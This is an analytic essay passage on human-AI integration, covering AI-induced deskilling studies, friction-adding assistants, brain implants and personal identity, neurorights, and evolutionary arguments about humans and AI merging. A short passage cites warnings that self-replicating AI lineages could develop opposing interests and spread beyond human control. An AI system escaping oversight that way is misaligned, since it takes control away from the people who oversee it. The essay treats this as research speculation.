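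A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

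| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a modest decline but not one as large as the Polish estimate, though the two studies counted different things. Among the inexperienced doctors, gains from ordinary practice over about 17 months could have hidden a small loss, and a few of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

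Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when the researchers measured their work on others, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking it, and a habit like that could plausibly come and go with the AI. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians had little to lose because they never came to rely on AI. It didn't improve their results, and some may have paid it little attention.

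Students may be at greater risk because they haven't yet acquired the skills they hand over. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems it could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Other changes in those years may have contributed, but the supervised questions show what students could do without help. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate become less able to work alone and therefore delegate more. Older students and those with more experience of AI were not necessarily more careful. As *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes, the proposal comes from a survey of 299 students, and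 a survey can't show such a cycle happening.

Trainees can also learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and reported that those who had trained with AI did better in their later work. A sample of six can't settle much, but the result illustrates the difference between using a tool while learning and having it do the learner's work.

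### Skills lost and skills no longer needed

A defender of the extended mind could say that most of these experiments test the wrong thing. Testing a doctor without her AI is like testing Otto's memory without his notebook. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without it. If a hospital always uses the system, its patients might do better even though its doctors have become worse without it.

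This reply is fair for some skills. Few engineers regret that they can't use a slide rule. But a skill is unnecessary only if the tool will be available whenever the task comes up and somebody can still tell when the tool is wrong. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a mathematical model of reliance on AI, tracks both a person's ability to reason without AI and the stock of work that the person produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct. Someone whose unaided ability falls because the tasks have changed may be fine, but if her stock of uncheckable work is growing, she is relying on luck or on the company.

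Colonoscopy doesn't clearly pass this test. Zhou's hospital found adenomas in 40.1 percent of examinations with AI and 41.8 percent without it, and stopped using the system. A doctor there who had lost some skill would have gained nothing in exchange. Pedersen and colleagues add that patients with inflammatory bowel disease may have abnormalities unlike those in the system's training data. A doctor has to notice what the AI misses in such patients, which takes much the same skill as working alone.

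Having an AI write a student's essay fails it more plainly. A teacher assigns an essay on whether loyalty requires unconditional support only so that the student will practice forming an argument, and a student who has an AI write it doesn't get that practice. An office worker who hands over a routine report may lose nothing she wants. The same delegation can therefore be sensible for one person and self-defeating for another, and a brain scan can't show the difference.

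### An assistant that resists its user

Some researchers want AI systems to preserve these skills by making things harder for their users. In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept that AI is becoming part of the self but conclude that person and AI should constrain each other, which they call "cognitive co-regulation". People would keep responsibility for goals, values and judgment, while the AI would handle large-scale pattern recognition and explore alternatives. Gutoreva and her colleagues blame the loss of skill on unstructured delegation, and think people can safely delegate a good deal if there are explicit limits, such as requiring justifications, signaling uncertainty and drawing on diverse sources.

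The writing coach Prober.ai refuses to generate or rewrite text, so the student has to do the writing (*Prober.ai*, 2026). This is sensible for someone learning to argue, but it would frustrate someone who only needs a letter to cancel a gym membership. The restriction should depend on whether the person still needs the skill or wants to keep it, which the person can usually judge better than the assistant.

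Gutoreva and colleagues go too far in arguing that designing the human-AI pair this way should replace external control as the route to safety. An AI system working alone overnight has no user to constrain it and no user's thinking to constrain. When there is a user, someone still has to decide what the constraints are. If the company decides, an assistant that claims to protect its user's judgment could be steering her toward whatever suits the company.

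Users could choose the constraints in advance. People set alarm clocks knowing they will resent them in the morning, and a student could tell an assistant in September not to write her essays, even if she asks it to in December. But a company that profits from effortless use has little reason to offer such a setting or to make it hard to switch off. Brown observes that the lack of friction makes phones useful and also makes their users easy to exploit. If companies won't add friction, schools, employers or regulators would have to require it, which is the kind of collective policing that Brown and Brooks recommend for phones.

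## Brain implants and the survival of the person

People can put away a phone that turns out to be a parasite, but Elon Musk proposes a connection to AI that would be much harder to undo. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) quotes his suggestion that people could escape obsolescence through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016, and he has described the goal as a symbiosis.

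### The case for merging

Musk predicts that AI will outdo people at most useful work. People have to type, tap or speak to communicate with machines, which is far slower than the way machines exchange data with each other. He argues that a fast enough link to the brain would remove that delay and let people draw on AI almost as they draw on their own memory, which would keep them useful and perhaps in charge.

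The prediction looks much stronger now than when Musk made it, but the idea that the delay is what holds people back is weaker. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the most likely reason is that the person misjudges when to trust the AI. A faster link would only let them make the same mistake sooner. To keep up with a machine that thinks better than they do, people would probably need it to do some of their thinking. That would go well beyond a faster link to a merger, in which AI components take over functions of the brain.

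The philosopher Susan Schneider told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that she worries people will feel pressured to get implants to stay competitive at work or in college. Someone whose colleagues all had implants would fall behind without one, but getting one would give them no advantage over those colleagues.

### What implants do in late 2026

A brain-computer interface detects brain activity and translates it into commands for a machine. Fewer than 200 people worldwide have had one implanted, according to a *Financial Times* count repeated in Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη*. That count includes even a man who received his during brain cancer surgery, in a trial that lasted a few days. Companies in the field nevertheless raised more than $1 billion in 2026, compared with $1.56 billion in the previous four years combined.

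Neuralink's surgical robot inserts fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. The company had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start a pivotal trial in people with the nerve disease ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is the large study the FDA requires before a device can go on sale. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant.

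China's regulator approved a brain implant called NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, in March 2026. ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026) says it is for people whose neck injuries have left them unable to grasp things. Its electrodes lie on top of the brain's tough outer membrane and pick up signals that control an air-powered glove. Surgeons had used NEO in 36 procedures before it was approved, and every patient's grip improved somewhat, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world's first invasive brain implant*. The first commercial recipient had his operation in Shanghai on July 13, as *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) reports.

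Synchron avoids opening the skull by sending a mesh tube up through the jugular vein. Ten people received the first version of its implant. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that trial sites for the second version have stopped enrolling volunteers because of a cable fault, which the company says is not a safety problem. Another company, Paradromics, is trying to restore speech. Its first trial participant is a 68-year-old woman in Michigan with a disease that makes her speech very hard to understand. News India Times' *She lost her voice* explains that AI uses her brain activity to identify the sounds she is trying to make and assembles them into words and sentences, which a computer reads aloud.

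None of this is close to a merger. An able-bodied person using a mouse sends a computer about 8 to 10 bits of information per second. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one has exceeded it, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Some have typed up to 40 words a minute. *When Two Become One*, by Zohny and Savulescu, reports that research systems that decode attempted speech have reached 62 and 78 words a minute. People in conversation speak about twice as fast. So the best implants let a paralyzed person control a computer about as fast as most people do by hand, and communicate more slowly than most people speak. That is wonderful for a paralyzed person, but it won't help an able-bodied person keep up with AI.

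These devices also leave the thinking to the brain. Noland Arbaugh, the first Neuralink recipient, has electrodes in his brain that read signals for moving a cursor. Vance's claim in *The Merge* that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" therefore seems exaggerated. In Licklider's terms, he is closer to a mechanically extended man. The speech implant goes slightly further, because its AI helps work out which words the woman meant. An artificial hippocampus, which Theodore Berger's lab at the University of Southern California has been developing for people who can't form new memories, would go further still.

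Arbaugh has clearly gained from the implant. After an accident paralyzed him from the neck down in 2016, he worked a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Now he plays chess and video games by thinking about where the cursor should go. But several threads slipped out of his brain within weeks of the operation, and he lost control of the cursor until Neuralink changed its software. He depends on the company in a way that no phone user does. Nobody yet knows how safe such devices are over many years. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that studies are small, sometimes overlap and rarely follow people for long enough, and advises against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

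### Schneider's objection

Schneider's main objection would apply even if the surgery were perfectly safe. In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), she imagines someone who adds a chip for working memory, then another that connects to the internet, and then further enhancements. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. If the result is a different person, the customer would have died as a result of the enhancements they bought.

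Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, make this more precise with the idea of an essential property, which is anything a person must keep to go on existing. A person can change hair color and survive, but giving up an essential property would end their life, however clever and long-lived their successor was. We therefore can't know whether a merger is worth having until we know which properties are essential. Philosophers have argued about this question, known as the problem of personal identity, for centuries without settling it.

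Their disagreement matters here because the main theories give different answers about the same operation. Turner and Schneider consider four:

- On the soul theory, a person continues as long as the same immaterial soul does.
- On the brain theory, a person is a material thing, the brain and body, and thought can't move to a different material.
- On the psychological theory, a person continues through links of memory, belief and character.
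- On the no-self view, which Turner and Schneider associate with the Buddha, Hume and Nietzsche, experiences exist but no underlying person has them.

### One brain in four stages

Suppose Ruth, a court interpreter, decides to merge with AI in stages. At each stage, surgeons remove some brain tissue and install AI components that perform the same functions. The first components take over 1 percent of her brain's functions, such as fine control of one hand. By 25 percent, the components also form her new memories, and by 50 percent they handle her languages. At 100 percent, no brain tissue is left. Nobody knows how to count brain functions, so these percentages are rough. Suppose also that every operation succeeds. After each one, Ruth still remembers her childhood, has the same temperament and sense of humor, and says she feels fine.

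| Theory | 1% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soul | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |
| Brain | Survives | Survives | Probably survives | Dies |
| Psychological | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives, unless copied |
| No self | No one to lose | No one to lose | No one to lose | No one to lose |

On the soul theory, the percentages don't matter in themselves. Ruth survives if her soul stays with the altered brain and body, and she could lose it at the first operation or never. She would behave the same way in either case, so we couldn't tell by watching her whether she had lost it. To judge that, someone who believes in souls would need a further belief about what keeps a soul attached to a brain, which the surgeon can't supply.

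On a very strict version of the brain theory, Ruth would be exactly the matter she was made of at age six, and she would have ceased to exist long before any surgery. The futurist Ray Kurzweil makes a similar point. He says that neurons replace all their molecules within a month, and he compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it flows past rocks. A defender of the brain theory can answer that living tissue renews itself while continuing to work as the same organ, whereas a chip is a new part that somebody else made. That difference is real, but it isn't obvious why survival should depend on it.

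On this more moderate version, Ruth survives the early operations. People keep their identity through strokes and brain surgery, and surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, yet nobody concludes that the child has died. That suggests Ruth could survive the 50 percent stage too, though the comparison is imperfect because the child's remaining half does all the thinking, while Ruth's shares it with a machine. She dies somewhere between that stage and 100 percent. Schneider calls this "brain drain". The theory doesn't identify which operation kills her, and it would be strange if one particular cell made the difference. Someone who identifies Ruth with her whole living body might think she survives longer, since her heart and lungs are untouched.

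On the psychological theory, the material doesn't matter, so a merger that preserves everything Ruth remembers and cares about preserves Ruth. But a badly designed component that replaced only 1 percent of her brain could end her life if it rewrote her memories or character, even if the other 99 percent worked normally. The improvements people would want from chips are therefore a greater threat to survival on this theory than the chips themselves. Making Ruth a hundred times cleverer might change her far more than faithfully replacing every neuron would.

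Copying is a bigger problem for the view that a person survives if their psychology continues. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, which Schneider uses as her example, a dying man named Jake Sullivan pays a company to scan his brain and build an android with his mind. He expects to wake up as the android. Instead he climbs out of the scanner with the same brain tumor, while the android leaves to live his life. Both have his memories and believe they are Jake, but they are two people, so having Jake's psychology can't be enough to make someone Jake.

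Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. She concludes that this rules out uploading as a way to survive, because the man in the scanner follows such a path and the android doesn't. It wouldn't rule out a gradual replacement like Ruth's, though, because her mind never leaves her head. If technicians then copied Ruth's finished components into a second body, the original would still be the one with the continuous path. Some philosophers prefer a rule that a person survives only if there is no copy, which has the odd result that Ruth's survival could depend on whether someone elsewhere makes a copy of her.

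Turner and Schneider also reject the popular idea that the mind is a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, while minds exist in time and make things happen. A supporter could reply that Ruth is the running of the program rather than the program itself, and a running program does exist in time. This reply seems good enough to defend the psychological theory against their objection, but it doesn't solve the problem of copying, because two computers can run the same program at once.

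On the no-self view, there was never a person for the operation to kill, so Ruth should decide by asking how much happiness and suffering the merger would cause. This removes the risk of death, but also much of Musk's reason for merging. If nobody survives from one day to the next in the sense that matters to him, a merged successor who keeps pace with AI has not saved anyone from falling behind.

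### Whether anyone is still conscious

Survival is a separate question from consciousness. Ruth's successor might be conscious without being Ruth. Or the components might reproduce everything she did without any conscious experience, which would be worse than a change of identity.

Schneider thinks consciousness will be easier to investigate. In her "chip test", doctors use a chip to replace tissue in a brain area responsible for some part of conscious experience, then check whether the patient reports a loss. If patients kept reporting that colors had vanished after a chip replaced part of their visual system, that would be good evidence that the chip did not support color experience. A report of no loss would be harder to interpret, because a chip that copied the tissue's output perfectly would lead the patient to say "I see red just as before" whether or not anyone saw red. Ruth's assurance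 that she feels fine is weak evidence for the same reason.

### The jewel, and Parfit's reply

Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) is about this doubt. In it, every child receives a small computer called a jewel. For years the jewel receives the same input as the brain, and a second device corrects it whenever its output differs from the brain's. Once the two match closely enough, adults have surgeons destroy the brain and give the jewel control of the body. People do this because a jewel doesn't age and because their friends who have done it seem unchanged.

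The narrator worries about whether he would survive the switch. Then he finds that he can't control his body, which carries on without him, and realizes that he is the jewel. The correcting device has failed, so he and the brain have begun to think different things. The operation goes ahead as planned, and the jewel takes over. Nobody else notices that there were two minds in the skull and that one of them was destroyed.

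The story is fiction, but it shows that behavior can be perfect before and after a switch even if someone dies during it. It is a weaker objection to Ruth's plan than it may seem, because her tissue and its replacements never run as two complete minds side by side, so the surgeons have no second Ruth to destroy. Her own mind might still fade away as she loses the tissue, and the story doesn't settle whether it would.

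The philosopher Derek Parfit would say Ruth is asking the wrong question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a series of cases in which scientists replace more and more of his cells with exact duplicates. He thought it implausible that he would survive up to some exact percentage and die beyond it. Someone who knows everything about which cells were replaced and what the resulting person remembers and wants may have no further fact to learn about whether that person is "really" Parfit.

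Parfit supported this with another case, in which each half of his brain is transplanted into a different body and both people wake up remembering his life. He can't be both of them, since they are two people. But it would be odd to call the result as bad as death, since he would have survived if just one transplant had worked. Parfit concluded that what matters is being linked to someone in the future by memory, intention and character, not being the same person, and that one person can be linked in this way to two.

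For Ruth, this changes a yes-or-no question into one of how much of what she cares about carries on. The speed of the change could matter. Zohny and Savulescu, who discuss two people joining their brains to each other, suggest that a sudden merger could break the direct links of memory and character and so amount to the death of an identity, while a gradual one could preserve those links. Ruth's five-year plan may therefore be better than a single weekend of surgery, even if both leave her with the same components.

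Parfit's argument answers Schneider only in part. Jake Sullivan is still going to die on the moon, even though he has a successor with all his memories, and it's hard to tell him that he has lost little. Parfit also assumes that the future person has experiences. If Ruth's components aren't conscious, a perfect record of her memories and plans gives her nothing that matters, so she would still have to consider consciousness even if she gave up on identity.

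### Adding without removing

Turner and Schneider look for an enhancement that could avoid the problem. They first suppose that the psychological theory is true, in which case a device that brings back memories someone would otherwise lose could strengthen the links that make her the same person. They mention lifelogs, cameras that people wear to record their days, and note that Otto's notebook could also be seen as preserving him.

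This works less well on a narrative version of the theory, in which a person also has to connect her memories into a story of her life. If a device selects the pictures and writes the story, the result may be closer to a biography than an autobiography. Turner and Schneider leave open whether that weakens her identity, since the story might serve its purpose even if she didn't write it.

In case the brain theory is true, Turner and Schneider recommend that AI components supplement healthy brain tissue rather than replace it. Ruth would keep her whole brain and add a second memory beside her own. She would then survive on the brain theory, and also on the psychological theory as long as the additions didn't change her too much. Following this advice means giving something up whichever theory is right, but it protects her if the brain theory is. Turner and Schneider also warn that even supplements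 could be radical enough to end a person, depending on what her essential properties are.

This is sensible advice for anyone who mainly wants to stay alive, but it is much less useful for keeping up with AI. Making the merger safer for Ruth therefore weakens Musk's argument. If every thought still has to pass through her neurons, they limit how fast she can think. If the added components do the hard work by themselves and her brain approves the result, she is in the same position as a doctor who signs off on an AI's diagnosis, even though the AI is in her head.

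### What the law protects

Lawmakers have not chosen between these theories, but they have begun to decide what about the brain deserves protection. Supporters call such protections neurorights. Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires the legislature to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. This wording treats the brain as the place where a person is most vulnerable, which fits the brain theory. Someone who thinks she is her memories would also want her brain protected, as long as her memories are stored there.

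Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then sued Emotiv, an American company whose headset records brain activity from the scalp. Emotiv had stored his recordings on its servers. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete them and held that using such data for research required specific consent. The court treated Girardi as someone with a right to control information about himself, even though nobody had altered his brain or threatened his survival. He would have that right on any of the theories except perhaps the no-self view.

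UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it advises against using the technology on children except for treatment, because their brains are still developing. It treats a person as someone who forms her own thoughts and needs time and privacy to do so. A narrower Connecticut law, which took effect in July 2026, adds data from measurements of the central nervous system to the consumer information that companies must handle with extra care. The law treats a person as little more than a consumer with private information.

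In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno came closest to adopting a theory of identity when they proposed a right to psychological continuity, which would protect people from having their personality or sense of self changed by others without consent. This right fits the psychological theory well. If the brain theory is true, the right protects the wrong thing in Ruth's case, because her personality would be intact when she died.

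Critics doubt that the brain needs rights of its own. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argued in *Novel Neurorights* (2022) that existing rights to privacy, integrity and freedom of thought already provide most of the protection needed, and that adding more could weaken human rights in general. Both sides can cite the Emotiv case, because the court relied on both the amended guarantee of mental integrity and the older right to privacy. Critics also object to treating brain data as special when a company can learn as much about someone's mood from what she watches late at night. California's 2024 law on neural data explicitly excludes information inferred from anything other than the nervous system. And if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, a law that protects only brain activity doesn't protect that part.

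The physician Joseph Fins worries instead that Chile's reform protects people from neurotechnology without doing enough for patients who need it. A rule that delays an implant harms someone like Arbaugh.

None of these laws would do much for Ruth, who agreed to every operation. Turner and Schneider propose that a regulator require sellers to explain the dispute over personal identity, much as drug companies must disclose side effects. They also suggest counseling like the sessions many hospitals require before a genetic test. A counselor could tell Ruth that respectable theories differ on whether the last operation will kill her, but couldn't give her the odds, which most patients ask for.

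## Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Ruth's merger would happen within one person's brain. Some evolutionary biologists think that humans and AI could also combine over generations, without surgery, until natural selection acted on the two together. People would then be parts of a larger unit, roughly as cells are parts of a body.

### How two microbes became one cell

Biologists call an event of this kind a major evolutionary transition in individuality. Genes that once copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes, single cells formed plants and animals, and solitary insects formed colonies. Each time, the result was a new evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that selection acts on it as a whole. A beehive is one because hives differ and found new hives, which resemble the old ones because their bees come from the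 same queen's line. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the biologist Paul Rainey (2023) points out that human societies can displace one another but, unlike hives, don't leave offspring societies that resemble them.

Rainey's model for a union with AI is the origin of the complex cell, which makes up all animals, plants and fungi. A bacterium and an archaeon (a microbe that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life) began living closely together, and the bacterium ended up inside the archaeon. It then lost most of its genes, some of them to its host. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* says this loss was necessary to prevent cheating, presumably because a bacterium that fully controlled its own reproduction could have multiplied at the host's expense. The bacterium's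 descendants, the mitochondria, supply the cell with energy. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, but it lost its independence too. The cell passes on both partners when it divides, and neither can reproduce without the other.

One such merger is a weak basis for predictions. Nautilus' *The Unique Merger That Made You and Ewe and Yew* notes that it happened exactly once in more than 3 billion years, whereas single cells have formed many-celled creatures dozens of times.

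Rainey thinks a union can begin more easily than this suggests, because outside conditions can make selection act on partners that have no connection yet. In an experiment described in his 2023 paper, researchers used two strains of one bacterium, identical except that one glows red and the other green. They put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used samples from each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green strain, which grows faster, had taken over by the 35th round. When they chose the yellowest wells, the mixtures lasted. The selection rule had made each mixture survive or die out as a unit, even though the strains started with no connection.

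Rainey calls such outside conditions a scaffold. He expects that with enough time the strains would evolve ways to keep the balance themselves, and then nobody would need to enforce the rule. In human societies, laws and customs could serve as the scaffold.

### From dependence to a single unit

In September 2025, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg applied this thinking to AI in an opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They open by asking whether humans and AI could become so interdependent that selection acts on them collectively. MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reprints this opening.

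According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), AI already influences people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. People train AI systems, which then change how people behave. The more people rely on AI for memory and decisions, the harder it becomes to manage without it. Economic competition could favor the AI systems that fit most tightly into human life. In the extreme case, AI would coordinate what people remember and decide, while people would supply the energy, the bodies and the children.

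Rainey and Hochberg present this as speculation and acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, since the two microbes had separate ancestors, whereas people built AI. They also think it is hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), this is why they study past transitions, so that people can steer this one and keep their agency.

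Dependence alone is far from enough for an evolutionary transition. A modern city would starve without trucks, but trucks and city dwellers don't form an evolutionary individual. According to Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), combinations of humans and AI would also have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization in ways that let selection act on the combination. Rainey does not predict that this will happen.

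### Three ways AI could join the human line

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) addresses the gap in the analogy with the idea of an "autogenic" transition, which would begin with something a lineage produces from within itself. Rainey's best evidence that such a product can start evolving separately is a group of contagious cancers. The facial tumors of Tasmanian devils, for example, began as one animal's cells and now spread from devil to devil, accumulating mutations. Most products of a lineage never start evolving separately. Tools and language have changed human evolution a great deal, but in Rainey's view they have not created a new evolutionary individual.

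AI could follow three routes, two of which lead to an evolving composite. In the other, AI persists and improves without reproducing. Developers retrain a model and keep what works, so the system accumulates changes but has no offspring. It can still alter human evolution by changing who thrives and who has children with whom. Dairy herding also altered human evolution, by making it useful to digest milk in adulthood, but it didn't turn herders and cows into one individual. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions allow people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Even then, only the humans would evolve in Darwin's sense.

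AI systems could also become evolving lineages in their own right by copying themselves with variations. They could then pair up with humans, much as figs did with wasps, and if each partner's success came to depend on the other's, selection could act on the pair. But independent AI lineages may evolve interests opposed to ours, so the partnership would need policing of the kind that cleaner fish face. In a viewpoint for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) warned that self-replicating AI could rapidly spread beyond human control.

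The remaining route relies on people, rather than the machines themselves, to copy the AI. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents, shaped by years of use, onto a device for each child. A child would then inherit genes from its parents and an AI that had learned from them. Combinations of genes and AI that led to more surviving children would spread. Rainey expects people to become more dependent on their devices as this went on, until the law was no longer needed. He worries that a state or a religious group could control the copying and slip in algorithms that served its own goals.

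Rainey calls this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, but his example of businesses seems more plausible. Firms vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system stored all of a firm's routines, knowledge and decision rules, the owners could copy the system to another city and hire new staff there, and the new firm would resemble the old one. Fast-food chains already do some of this with a manual. Competition would favor the firms that copied best, and they would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI. Firms could reproduce this way in months, whereas inheritance by children takes a human generation. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* also focuses on organizations, because it remains unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could come under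 joint selection.

### Where present AI stands

Rainey puts today's large language models on the route where AI doesn't reproduce. That seems right, though AI by itself comes closer to meeting the conditions than this suggests. Developers copy openly available models, modify them, and copy the successful versions again, which amounts to variation, inheritance and selection. But people do the copying and choosing, and Rainey admits it is unclear what counts as reproduction in a system people design.

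The combination of a person and an AI does worse. It varies a little, since assistants remember different things about different users, but huge numbers of people use the same few models. Rainey says some inheritance already happens when parents hand down a phone with their apps on it or share their subscriptions with a child. This inheritance is weak because companies replace their models every few months. If a child born today received a copy of her parents' assistant, an update would overwrite most of it long before she could read.

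Rainey says that humans and their gut microbes would evolve as units if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and none arrived later. An AI update from the manufacturer does arrive later, and it reaches every family at once. Children also learn language from the whole community as well as from their parents, which may be why Rainey doesn't count speakers and their language as a composite.

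Humans can also still reproduce without AI. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* explains that in the established cases, the parts lose the ability to reproduce independently. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, January 2026), which Hochberg co-authored, describes people working with AI as "tightly-coupled but still distinctive agencies". So present AI changes the conditions under which people live and perhaps evolve, but the two do not form a composite that selection can act on.

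The Santa Fe Institute's September 2026 working group took a looser approach. Its members, who included biologists, philosophers, computer scientists and a historian of science fiction, discussed symbiogenesis as a way to think about AI as neither a tool nor a threat. They plan a position paper and research on "centaur" systems that combine human and machine intelligence. The organizer James Evans said the meeting had shown this was a promising way to rethink AI regulation. Google helped fund the meeting, and a company that sells AI might well prefer that lawmakers think of its product as part of its customers, though that doesn't make the idea wrong.

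### A success that its members might hate

This biology naturally suggests a lineage account of what a human being is, in which a person is a link in a line of descent and humanity is the whole line. Bodies, languages and ways of thinking can all change as long as each generation comes from the one before. On this account, a union with AI would only have to continue the line.

That answer requires too little. In a hypothetical population, one couple in a hundred lets an inherited AI choose both partners' jobs, friends and daily routines. These couples have three children each, while every other couple has one. If children copy their parents and marry within their own group, the managed families will make up 45 percent of the population after four generations and 71 percent after five. By evolutionary standards, the managed line would be a great success whether its members were delighted or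 miserable.

Past evolutionary transitions give some reason to expect that humans would lose autonomy. According to Rainey, the parts gave up autonomy in every known case as the whole took over. He warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, and told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organization. That is true, but complexity and stability are advantages for the whole, and people, unlike cells, have plans of their own to give up.

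Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that an evolutionary individual needn't be a cognitive one, so a human-AI composite could reproduce and adapt without having a mind. In that case, the people inside it would bear the losses and no larger self would enjoy the gains.

Rainey himself doesn't judge transitions by evolutionary success alone. In his 2023 paper he considers humans evolving into something like a beehive, with one reproductive line and everyone else serving it. He thinks this is extremely unlikely and calls it "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people living today. The lineage account can't explain that reaction, because the human lineage would continue in the hive.

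### AIs as humanity's descendants

The economist Robin Hanson takes the lineage account nearly to its limit. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that future AIs are literally our descendants. He describes Darwinian selection as working on anything that tends to cause similar things in the future with the same tendency. DNA is one way to do that, but culture has long been more important among humans. In his view, AI systems descend from us even though they have none of our DNA, because they are taking in nearly all the human culture they can absorb.

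Hanson then argues that evolution has made living things wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent toward their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks people who fear future AIs are treating descendants as rivals. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he compares this fear to wanting to stop anyone from leaving Earth because people in space might one day outnumber people on Earth. Nobody lives in space yet, so the people who would live there are our descendants, not an existing rival group.

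Part of this is persuasive, since most people don't care about DNA as such. Adoptive parents love children who share no more DNA with them than a stranger does, and a teacher may feel that her pupils carry on something of hers.

But Hanson's definition is too broad to settle what we owe to AI. He accepts that if someone kicks a pebble and it knocks others along, those pebbles are technically descendants, though not very valuable ones. Being a descendant in this sense can't be a reason to make sacrifices for something. One of his readers similarly objects that calling AIs descendants doesn't make people care about them as they care about their children. And if natural selection favors indulging descendants, that explains the instinct but doesn't show that anyone should follow it.

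Hanson argues that the most deserving descendants are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem most likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs will score well. Yet the harm criterion counts heavily against any AI that crowds out human children, who are our descendants by anyone's definition. His space analogy has a similar weakness. He allows that some hostility might make sense for people whose own descendants would be less suited to space than others. With AI, that exception could cover almost everyone, because a family can't ordinarily have AI grandchildren the way a family on Earth can have grandchildren in space.

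### What a successor would have to carry on

The blogger Scott Alexander is willing to consider AI successors but wants to know what they would be like. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) begins with a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Google's cofounder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander can imagine siding with Page if robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments and remember humans fondly, and with Musk if an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips.

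For Alexander, the two futures differ in how much of what he values survives. Consciousness matters most to him, and its disappearance might be a total loss. He hopes that anything intelligent enough to replace us would be conscious, but doubts that we can count on it. He also wants many distinct individuals, as well as art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI with almost any goal would study physics because physics is useful, but it might have no use for music.

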